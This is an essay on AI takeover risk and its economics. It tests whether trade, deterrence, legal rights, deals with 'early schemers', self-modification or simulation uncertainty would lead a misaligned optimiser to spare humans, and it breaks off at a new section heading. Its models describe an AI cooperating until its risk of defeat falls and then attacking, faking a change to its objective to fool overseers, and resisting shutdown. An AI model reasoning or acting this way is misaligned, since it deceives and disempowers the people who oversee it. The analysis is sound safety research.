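Traders don't have to care about each other. If an AI could get more of its objective by trading with people than by ignoring them, it might leave them alive and in business without valuing them at all. Even a far more capable AI might find something worth buying from people. Under the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, a party that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse at everything.

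People use this law to argue that humans will have work, earn enough from it to live on, and keep what they own. These three conclusions are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. A job may pay too little to live on, and someone who buys your goods may also take your land.

### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky works through an example of the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, then argues that the law wouldn't protect us. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia can make both faster.

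| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 hours | 30 + 20 = 50 hours |
| What each makes with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs |
| Total with trade | 9 + 16 = 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both countries end up with 30 of each. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

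Both countries can gain from trade because they have different *opportunity costs*, meaning what they give up by making one thing instead of another. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it is slower at making them. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as Yudkowsky's price of 2, leaves both countries better off.

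If Sylvania took a thousand times as long to make everything, there would still be a price at which both countries gain, because Sylvania would still give up 1.5 buns per hot dog. So even if AI will be vastly better than us at every task, that doesn't refute the argument. But the gain would be much smaller. At Yudkowsky's price, each hour that Sylvania spends making hot dogs for export saves Freedonia four minutes. At a thousandth of the speed, it would save Freedonia about a quarter of a second, which is less time than it would take to place the order.

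### The option the law leaves out

The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, assuming that both parties will go on existing and keep the resources they started with. Yudkowsky writes that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". Sylvania's workers need food, farmland and kitchens, but the example doesn't include the option of Freedonia taking these for itself.

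Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can make 900 units of its objective from its own resources. Trading with humans raises this to 920. If it takes over the resources that humans use, it can make 1,000 units, minus the cost of the takeover, K. Taking over is the best of the three options if

$$1{,}000 - K > 920 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K < 80$$

| Cost of taking over (K) | Ignore humans | Trade | Take over | Best option |
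|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 900 | 920 | 880 | Trade |
| 90 | 900 | 920 | 910 | Trade |
| 50 | 900 | 920 | 950 | Take over |

In the row where K is 90, trade protects people. An AI that couldn't trade with them would do better by taking over, since 910 is more than 900. Trade makes this difference whenever K is between 80 and 100. Above 100, the AI wouldn't take over even without trade, and below 80, it takes over even though it loses the trade.

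More generally, let T be what the AI gains from trade, and H what it could make from the resources that humans use. It does best by taking over if

$$K < H - T$$

The 900 units cancel out, so having them doesn't make a single-objective optimiser any less interested in the other 80. The same is true of an optimiser that already has nearly all of the Sun's energy and would hardly notice going without the Earth's share.

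K includes the effort of taking over, the damage to useful things, and the risk of losing the conflict. The AI might bear most of this only once, but it would benefit from the resources for as long as it held them. If the other figures are yearly, taking over yields 80 more units a year than trade, so if K were 800, the AI would make up for it in ten years.

The AI also doesn't have to choose between trading with everyone and taking everything. Suppose the people who provide the 20 units of gain use resources that would be worth only 5 units to the AI. It could leave those people alone and take the rest, which would give it

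$$900 + 95 + 20 - K = 1{,}015 - K$$

If K is the same as for a complete takeover, this partial takeover is better still, and it beats peaceful trade with everyone whenever K is below 95. An AI's interest in trade therefore protects its useful trading partners, who could be a small part of humanity.

Trade and takeover have sometimes occurred together. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale and also took most of their land. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

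Most people and companies today buy what they want from their neighbours instead of seizing it. Police, courts and the prospect of reprisals make K high, and an AI that faced similar obstacles would have a similar reason to trade. But we need evidence that these obstacles would work against that AI, and the law of comparative advantage doesn't provide it. It is also unclear how better technology would change the balance. It could make people more useful to trade with, raising T, but it could also let the AI get more from each acre, raising H.

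### What happened to horses

A trading partner may also fail to produce enough to survive, even if nobody takes anything from it. Sylvania needs 45 hours of work to get its food at Yudkowsky's price, and about 43 at the best price Freedonia would accept. If Sylvania's people needed all of that food to survive but could work only 40 hours, they would starve despite their comparative advantage in hot dogs.

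*Learning (more) from horse employment history* applies this to a farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has three acres to plough, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

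Suppose hauling earns 10 cents per ton-mile. The horse then adds $1 a day to the farm's income. If it costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer does better without it. The farmer has to compare these two amounts, because neither the tractor's superiority at both jobs nor the horse's comparative advantage settles whether the horse is worth keeping.

Horses had survived earlier machines. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport also meant more goods to move. When a railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But railways needed horses to carry goods and people to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to a long record of failed predictions that machines would make horses obsolete.

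Motor vehicles and tractors gradually replaced horses in almost all of their jobs over the same period. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives figures for American farms.

| | Before or early in the change | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918) | Under 3 million |
| Cropland used to feed horses and mules | 93 million acres (1915) | 5 million acres |
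| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% (1920) | 97% |

A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Farmers who replaced it could use those acres to grow food for people, so the horse had to compete with other uses of the land. Horses also took time to look after. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944, tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in caring for animals, compared with 1917–1921. This may help explain why farmers kept replacing horses even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

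The number of horses fell mostly because breeders didn't replace all the animals that died, not because farmers killed them. As the price of an adult horse fell relative to the cost of rearing one, breeders raised fewer, and by about 1930 they were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to slaughter in federally inspected plants.

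The United States still had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. They survived because people liked having them around, an advantage humans wouldn't have with a paperclip maximiser.

People have other advantages that horses lacked. They can use new technology to become more productive, they own the AI industry, and they can vote to tax it. The decline of horses therefore doesn't show that people will decline too, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living.

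### Smith's case for scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at every task. AI needs computing power, or *compute*, and human brains and muscles don't. As long as compute is limited, using AI for one job means not using it for another, so some jobs may be worth leaving to people.

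In Smith's example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever the human can do instead, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. So they produce more when the human is the doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much in that job.

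This example has only one unit of compute to allocate. If somebody could supply another for $150, it would be worth buying to see the patient, because it would produce $1,000 of value. Five human appointments are worth as much as one with the AI, so if patients could get AI care at the $150 cost, a human doctor couldn't charge more than about $30 an appointment.

Smith replies to this kind of objection that comparative advantage still matters however much compute there is. He argues that a richer society will want more from AI, so AI will always have something else valuable to do. He is right that the opportunity cost of using AI doesn't fall to zero. But if suppliers can keep adding compute at $150 a unit, they will do so until the best remaining use is worth only $150. Human wages can be high only if compute is both finite and expensive to expand.

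The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a more general version of this result in 2025. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises it, wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate human work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero as compute expands. Wages could still be high if that compute were expensive.

Smith has reasons to expect compute to stay expensive. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed much less. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) adds that chip components are approaching the size of atoms. It acknowledges that the cost of running an AI system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser.

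That estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides one length by another, 48 nanometres by 0.34, but shrinking components in both directions on a flat chip would increase density by the square of that ratio. Chips also didn't become anywhere near 280 times denser in those two years. Most of the fall in cost must have come from other sources, such as more efficient models, so a limit on density wouldn't necessarily stop it.

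Smith's main caveat is that AI and people both need energy. If energy is the only limit on making more compute, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks something similar happened to horses, which competed with motor vehicles for urban land and people's time. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he says the economic danger is that AI will use up too much land and energy, and he calls for legal limits on data centres to prevent this.

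*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, objects that such limits are a political solution. They may work, but the limits would then be keeping people fed, and comparative advantage would only help explain what work people did.

The reply also argues that people may waste the materials they work with. Suppose a meal's ingredients cost $100, an AI cook turns them into a meal worth $150, and a human cook turns them into one worth $95. Nobody would hire the human even at a wage of zero. The hot-dog example leaves this out because labour is its only cost.

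Another objection in the reply is that it takes time to find someone, agree on a price and explain the job. One reader answered that AI will be so valuable elsewhere that people will accept worse work from humans. This answer works when hiring a human saves the AI time. But if explaining the job takes the AI longer than doing it, hiring makes less sense as the AI's time becomes more valuable.

### Can wages cover subsistence?

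Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AI as a large addition to the workforce. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a standard model in which total output is

$$Y = A\,L^a M^b N^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is machines and buildings, and N is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

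$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a\,A\,L^{a-1} M^b N^c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI makes the workforce 100 times larger and nothing else changes, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), so it falls to 16% of what it was. If there are also 100 times as many machines and buildings, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.1) and falls to 63%. It falls less because workers have more to work with, but it still falls because they share the same amount of land. In that case, technology would have to improve by about 58% to restore the old wage.

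Barnett thinks technology could well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years. He doubts it could do so forever, because growth of only 1% a year would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive after 30,000 years. Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers to the same land and energy will push wages down.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the resulting shortage of labour raises wages again. AI workers could fill that shortage for the cost of running them, so this floor on wages would disappear. Barnett guesses, without deriving the odds from the model, that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

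Wages could stay high if AI remained unable to do some essential work. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but often take a great deal of computation, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* therefore assumes that physical tasks take more compute than mental ones. In that model, people can keep the physical jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if compute is limited enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead predicts that people will keep the work whose results are hard to measure. Pay for that work would rise with the economy, but would collapse if someone found a way to measure the results.

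A small amount of such work might be enough. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation is roughly proportional to a measure of the remaining human work multiplied by a measure of the surrounding economy's productivity. If the measure of human work fell to a tenth and the measure of productivity grew twentyfold, labour income would double, but it would halve if the measure of productivity grew only fivefold.

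Good wages before full automation may therefore be a poor guide to wages after it. Smith's repost describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines complement human labour until they take over the last task. Wages then drop suddenly, though not to zero. Similarly, the factory owner spent 3.33 units on welfare until machines became good enough to do without workers.

### Keeping what people own

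Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. Barnett points out that people could live on dividends, government payments or charity, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare even though he expects wages to fall. A person who owned a small share of a fast-growing AI industry could live very comfortably without a job.

A comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people keep that share. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, or who will receive the gains. Smith assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he worries that AI might one day own itself. Barnett also says we shouldn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

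Smith's argument is therefore most useful for a future in which AIs remain property and governments can enforce the law. If compute is expensive to expand, or governments reserve enough land and energy for humans, many people could have well-paid work. But if nobody can stop a paperclip maximiser, no owner can collect its profits and no government can limit its use of land. To argue that such an AI would leave us what we own because it wants to trade, we would have to show that taking our resources would cost it more than H − T.

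## Test arguments from threats, promises and uncertainty

In the trade example, an AI left people alone when it would have lost too much by taking over. Other agents can increase that loss, and they can also reward the AI for leaving them alone. Serving V becomes the best means to U mainly when somebody who cares about V makes the amount of U the optimiser gets depend on whether it serves V. For example, a company that cares only about profit will keep poison out of a river if an inspector takes samples and the fines are larger than the savings.

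The arrangement works only under three conditions:

- The other agent can observe whether the optimiser has complied.
- The other agent can reward or punish it by enough to matter, and will do so.
- The optimiser can't cheaply bypass the other agent by deceiving it, disabling it, seizing the reward, or getting the same thing elsewhere.

We can put the first two conditions into one inequality. Suppose people give the optimiser a reward worth R units of U if they believe it has complied. Let a be the chance that they pay when it really has complied, b the chance that they pay when it hasn't, and c the cost of complying. It does better by complying if

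$$(a-b)R > c$$

Suppose a reward would advance the optimiser's objective by 100 and complying would set it back by 20. If the chance of getting the reward is 95% when the optimiser complies (a) and 10% when it doesn't (b), complying raises the expected reward by 85, so the optimiser complies. If it learns to fake compliance so well that b rises to 80%, complying raises the expected reward by only 15, so it stops complying. If a and b are equal, no reward is large enough to make it comply. People who would reward the optimiser whatever it did, out of kindness or carelessness, therefore give it no reason to comply.

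The inequality assumes that the third condition holds. Yudkowsky's example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie is worth more than $77 to him, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less from someone else.

### How much risk keeps the peace

In the earlier example, peaceful trade gave the AI 920 units of its objective, and taking over gave it 1,000 minus the cost. Suppose the direct cost is 10, so a successful takeover yields 990. But people may be able to defeat the AI, and if they do, it makes nothing. If q is the chance of defeat, peace is better when

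$$990(1-q) < 920 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{70}{990} \approx 7.1\%$$

So even a one-in-ten chance of people stopping the AI would make peace better for it than attacking now.

This leaves out a third option, which is to cooperate until q falls and then attack. Suppose q is 10% today but will fall to 1% after the first tenth of the period, and that the AI keeps whatever it made before attacking.

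| Policy | Expected yield |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 891 |
| Cooperate throughout | 920 |
| Cooperate for the first tenth, then attack | 92 + 882 = 974 |

The AI cooperates for the first tenth of the period, then faces the original comparison again for the rest, with the same break-even of about 7%. The argument from risk therefore supports lasting peace only if q stays above 7% for as long as the AI exists.

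An AI may also postpone an attack that would already benefit it. If q were 5% today, attacking now would yield 940, more than permanent peace would, but waiting for q to fall to 1% would yield 974. An AI that has behaved well for years may therefore already stand to gain from attacking but expect better odds later.

The figure of 920 also depends on people letting a peaceful AI carry on. If there is a 10% chance that they will replace it before it makes anything, however it behaves, peace is worth 828, and the break-even risk rises to about 16%. A threat to switch off an AI if it attacks is therefore a weaker deterrent when the AI expects people to switch it off anyway.

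### Would legal rights make cooperation last?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take up this last problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They point out that the law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's should expect to be deleted or retrained. They model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose either to ignore the other or to attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently.

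| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein are right that only the order of the payoffs matters, but they assume that order. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 2,900 instead of 5,000, because war destroys so much, neither side would gain by attacking first and peace could last without any new rights.

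Given their payoffs, several obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI with further punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be switched off. A contract not to attack is worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be shut down harms people roughly as much as it benefits the AI, so the AI would doubt that people would keep honouring it.

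They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it wished. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

That number settles less than it seems to. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Suppose each side commits at the start either to trading or to attacking. If C is the total value of trading and p is the chance that the other side will trade, then trading is better when

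$$pC > 5{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1{,}000}{C-4{,}000}$$

At 1,667 trades, C is 5,001, and each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. At twice as many trades, each would have to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help even if they left the payoffs unchanged, by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

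They also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, perhaps because there is a 0.1% chance each time that trading will end, then all future trades together are worth at most 3,000 and can never reach 5,000.

In the model, a side can trade first and attack later, but attacking a peaceful opponent brings its total payoff to 5,000 however many trades came before, as if it lost everything it had earned. An AI that kept its earnings would compare the attack only with the trades still to come. Peace would then last only while future trade was worth more than attacking. Trade could lose value as AIs found substitutes for human work, and attacking could become more valuable as there was more wealth to seize.

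### What a stronger AI would leave us

Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI could use its rights to grow rich and powerful before attacking. They argue that it would have to become very powerful before it could expect to gain from attacking, because war destroys resources. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects war to leave it with 40% of the original resources on average, and prefers any peaceful split that gives it more.

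We can extend this to unequal opponents. If the AI wins with probability w and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the AI expects w(1 − d) from war. The most that humans can keep while the AI still prefers peace is

$$1 - w(1-d)$$

| AI's chance of winning (w) | Share destroyed by war (d) | AI's expected share from war | Most that humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
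| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

Salib and Goldstein are right that the incentive for peace disappears only at an extreme, but the amount of V it supports can fall a long way before then. An AI that accepted half of everything when the sides were equal would have a reason to demand new terms once it was sure of winning. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack while they were still ahead, a pattern that writers on war call the Thucydides Trap.

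Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose its rights if it improved its own abilities without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI become ungovernable, since the breach might do no immediate harm. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and the right to comprehensive privacy. People could also make war less attractive to an AI, for example with an off switch that only sometimes works, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In the break-even example, a switch that worked one time in ten would be enough, as long as the AI couldn't find out how to disable it.

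Giving an AI rights could still make things worse if it uses them to become unbeatable when people could have defeated it earlier. Salib and Goldstein answer that, without rights, an AI of moderate power would almost certainly attack anyway, so in most cases rights would at worst delay the conflict. That answer depends on the payoffs in their first table. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite, and Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This supports the general mechanism, but in none of these cases could one side quickly copy itself or learn to do all of the other's work.

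### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Other proposals concern AIs that can't yet take control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, discusses AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It proposes paying such an AI to help make later ones safe. The AI could reveal its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, or disclose the signals that AIs use to collude.

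Such an AI has poor alternatives. Its developer will soon replace it, and its successor may have different goals. It could try to shape the successor's goals in secret, but its own developers have just failed to give it the goals they intended, even though they could work openly.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a 0.5% chance of gaining control of everything. People offer it a share x of future resources, and it thinks there is a 25% chance that they will be in a position to pay and will do so. It accepts if

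$$0.25x > 0.005 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > 2\%$$

Suppose the AI's help would cut the chance of a takeover by a later AI from 30% to 20%. Without a deal, people can expect to keep 70% of future resources. If they give up just over 2% in a deal, they can expect to keep about 78%. Both sides gain, even though the AI cares only about paperclips. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources less than the last would accept an even smaller share, as a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* emphasises.

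The 25% is the hard part because an AI can't sue, its developers control what it remembers, and they sometimes train AIs on invented facts. Redwood Research suggests paying into a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. A higher offer can make up for some distrust, but an implausibly high one may look like a trick.

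*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that deals face obstacles besides credibility. The gains may be too small. If the AI's help cut the risk only from 30% to 29.5%, people would expect to keep about 69% after giving the AI 2%, which is less than the 70% they could expect without a deal. A technology company also has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. And if progress is fast, AI may go very quickly from being controllable without a deal to being too powerful to accept any offer people can make.

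The same essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as a payment for evidence of misalignment that people can check at once, over paying an AI for promises that nobody can verify for years. Redwood Research was more hopeful about such promises in an earlier proposal, because the deal gives the AI "equity in a future where humans are in control". That gives the AI a reason to keep its promise, but only while it expects to do better under human control than by trying to take over.

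Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals have to be made early because they depend on neither side knowing who will win. Suppose a human and an AI each have an even chance of controlling everything. If both would much rather be sure of half than gamble on the whole, they can agree to share. Once one has won, it has no reason to agree. But a paperclip maximiser values a guaranteed half and an even chance of the whole equally, so it would share only if sharing also saved it something, such as the resources a fight would use up.

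Readers may also reasonably ask whether an AI system has anything to bargain for. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes that it is hard to discuss such deals without treating AIs like people. The essay on barriers sets a low standard for a deal, requiring only that the AI behave better when people make offers and respond to whether they seem likely to follow through. Researchers can test for both without settling whether the AI is conscious.

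### Changing the objective to earn trust

A promise is hard to believe if the promiser will later have a reason to break it. An AI that could rewrite its own objective might solve this by making itself want to keep the promise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, examine when an agent would do this. In their example, a paperclip maximiser's programmers are considering switching it off. Promising to look after the programmers would be useless, because they know it will have no reason to keep its word once safe. So it changes its objective to give their desires as much weight as paperclips.

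Bostrom expected agents to protect their goals, but here the paperclip maximiser expects to make more paperclips by giving up its single-minded pursuit of them. It can't get the same benefit by keeping its objective and acting kindly, because the programmers respond to the objective itself. For this to work, three things generally have to be true:

1. The agent expects to do better by its *old* objective if it changes.
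2. Its success depends on how other agents treat it.
3. The others can see at least part of its objective.

The third option is to fake the change. Suppose a real change would lead the AI to spend half its resources on people, leaving 500 units of paperclips. If it fakes the change successfully, it makes 1,000 units, and if people catch it, it makes none. Faking is better if the chance of being caught is below 50%. The AI could also make a real change but hide a program that will later restore the old objective. Miller and colleagues expect others to look for such tricks, and the changed AI would look for them too, since it would have a reason to protect its new objective.

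If the change is real and permanent, V is now part of the AI's objective instead of a means to it. This gives the argument an advantage over every kind of bargain, because the AI goes on serving V after people lose the power to punish it.

But giving two goals equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal shares of resources. Suppose the new objective adds points for paperclips to points for human welfare, and a tonne of matter yields 100 points as paperclips or 90 as welfare. An optimiser would turn every tonne into paperclips. To guarantee people a share, the objective would have to award fewer points for each additional paperclip than for the last, or include a minimum for human welfare.

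Later bargains could also undo the change. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by each giving equal weight to both goods. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its objective. They agree because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their shared objective. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, although each of its two changes looked worthwhile when it made them. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was bad by its first objective, but a partner would then have had less reason to trust it. An AI that had given weight to human welfare could bargain that weight away in the same way.

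Miller and colleagues think an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its objective, because it would not need anyone's trust.

### Cooperative decision theories

A *decision theory* is an account of how an agent should choose. On some theories, including functional decision theory, an agent should take into account that accurate copies and predictions of it will match its decision. If two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma above, each can reason that the other will choose as it does, so they both cooperate and get 3,000 instead of 1,000. Some people infer that an advanced AI would cooperate with humans too.

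The inference overlooks why the agents cooperate. Each does so because this leads the other to do the same, in the sense that these theories count, and so gets it more of its objective. Let a be the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and b the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent doesn't. On the same payoffs, cooperating is better when

$$3{,}000a > 1{,}000 + 4{,}000b$$

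| Other player | a | b | Value of cooperating | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 100% | 0% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| A good judge of the agent | 90% | 30% | 2,700 | 2,200 |
| A fair judge | 90% | 50% | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Someone who trusts everybody | 100% | 100% | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Humans are unlikely to resemble the exact copy. Suppose people have confined a paperclip maximiser and will release it if it promises them half of everything it later controls. Its future choice can influence their decision only if they can predict that choice from its workings. If they release any AI that seems sincere, they will also release the ones that intend to cheat. An AI that means to keep the bargain has a reason to make its workings easy to read, but one that means to cheat has a reason to imitate an honest AI.

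People who could predict an AI's distant decisions that reliably might also be able to build an AI that cared about them, and then they wouldn't need the bargain. Checking for one commitment could still be easier than instilling a whole set of values. But the commitment would have to specify what people want done with their half, and working that out is a large part of instilling those values.

People also compete with each other. If several developers have confined AIs, the developer who asks for the smallest share may get the deal, or a developer may release its AI without asking for anything because a rival is close behind.

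### An AI that might be in a simulation

Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors, so that sunlight could still reach the Earth, would deprive an AI of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. An optimiser would still need a reason to accept this loss, but a very small reason would be enough.

In a reply, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi argued that uncertainty could give an AI a reason to spare humans. An AI that has just defeated humanity may be unable to rule out that it is in a simulation. If humans keep control in some possible futures, they could simulate AIs that seem to have won and make real paperclips for the ones that spare the simulated humans.

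Let s be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation, R the real reward for sparing people, and c the real cost of sparing them if it isn't in one. It does better by sparing them if

$$sR > (1-s)c$$

If the reward is a millionth of the Sun's output and sparing people means giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output, s has to be only about 0.045%. To get the AI to give up half of the Sun's output at a credence of 1%, people would have to offer it about 50 times the Sun's entire output. At best, the argument gives the AI a reason to give up a small share, although the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be enough for everybody alive.

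One reply is that the AI could find out whether it is in a simulation. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation within it, so the AI could try to solve a problem that would be too hard for its simulators. People might respond by simulating only the first days after a takeover, before the AI could run such a test. But the AI could spare everyone until it had run the test and then decide whether to continue, so this would be another case of temporary cooperation.

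The AI also has to consider other possible simulators, who might reward AIs for using all the available sunlight or for building gold obelisks. Whether it has reason to spare people depends on how much more likely it is to receive a reward for doing so than an equal reward for using their sunlight. Surviving humans would have an obvious motive to offer the first reward, while it is harder to think who would offer the second. But nobody has a sound way to estimate either probability.

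The AI could also comply while giving up less. It could scan everyone's brain, store the records, and use the sunlight. If it later found evidence that someone would reward it for having living humans, it could try to recreate them. Simulators who wanted to protect people would have to make clear that records don't count.

Finally, people might simulate the AI and punish it for killing them, rather than reward it for sparing them. An agent known to give in to threats invites more of them, so the AI might adopt a policy of ignoring them. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that rewrites its objective to heavily penalize giving in to blackmail. They also note that blackmail is hard to define, since a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand. An AI could reasonably respond to offers while refusing threats, so a simulation proposal is stronger if it relies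 on rewards.

### Which links survive as the agent grows

A link can fail because the agent becomes harder to defeat, or because it finds new options without becoming stronger. For example, the first condition fails if an AI learns to deceive inspectors, and the third fails if it finds another supplier of computing power.

| What gives the AI a reason to serve V | What happens as its power and options grow |
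|---|---|
| People might defeat a takeover | The reason ends when the risk falls below the break-even point, unless human defences keep up |
| Future trade under legal rights is worth more than war | The reason weakens as war becomes cheaper and substitutes for people improve |
| A weak AI gets more from a deal than from working alone | The AI loses interest if it becomes able to win, but help it has already given may still protect people from later AIs |
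| The AI changed its objective to gain trust | V remains protected if the change was real and nothing reverses it, but an AI that is already dominant has no reason to make the change |
| People's choices depend on an accurate reading of the AI | The reason ends if the AI becomes too complex to read or too good at imitating honesty |
| The AI might be in a simulation that rewards mercy | Better tests may rule this out, but the Earth's sunlight costs no more than before |

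The deal with a weak AI and the change of objective can have effects that last after the AI is no longer weak. People have to secure these effects while the AI still needs something from them, and they have to be able to check that they got what they bargained for. Otherwise, they need to keep enough power over the AI for as long as it exists.

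## Apply the same test to claims about power and resources

People need to bargain with an AI, or keep power over it, only if it would otherwise try to take power. The usual reason to expect this is that power and resources help with almost any objective. Kindness and trade help with many objectives too, but that isn't enough to show that an optimiser would choose them, because something else may serve its objective better. The same objection applies to power and resources.

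Gaining power or resources isn't always the best way for an agent to achieve its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he might fail.

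Anyone who claims that an agent will pursue power has to consider what the agent would give up and risk to get it, as well as the benefit of having it.

### Why "gather resources" is hard to beat

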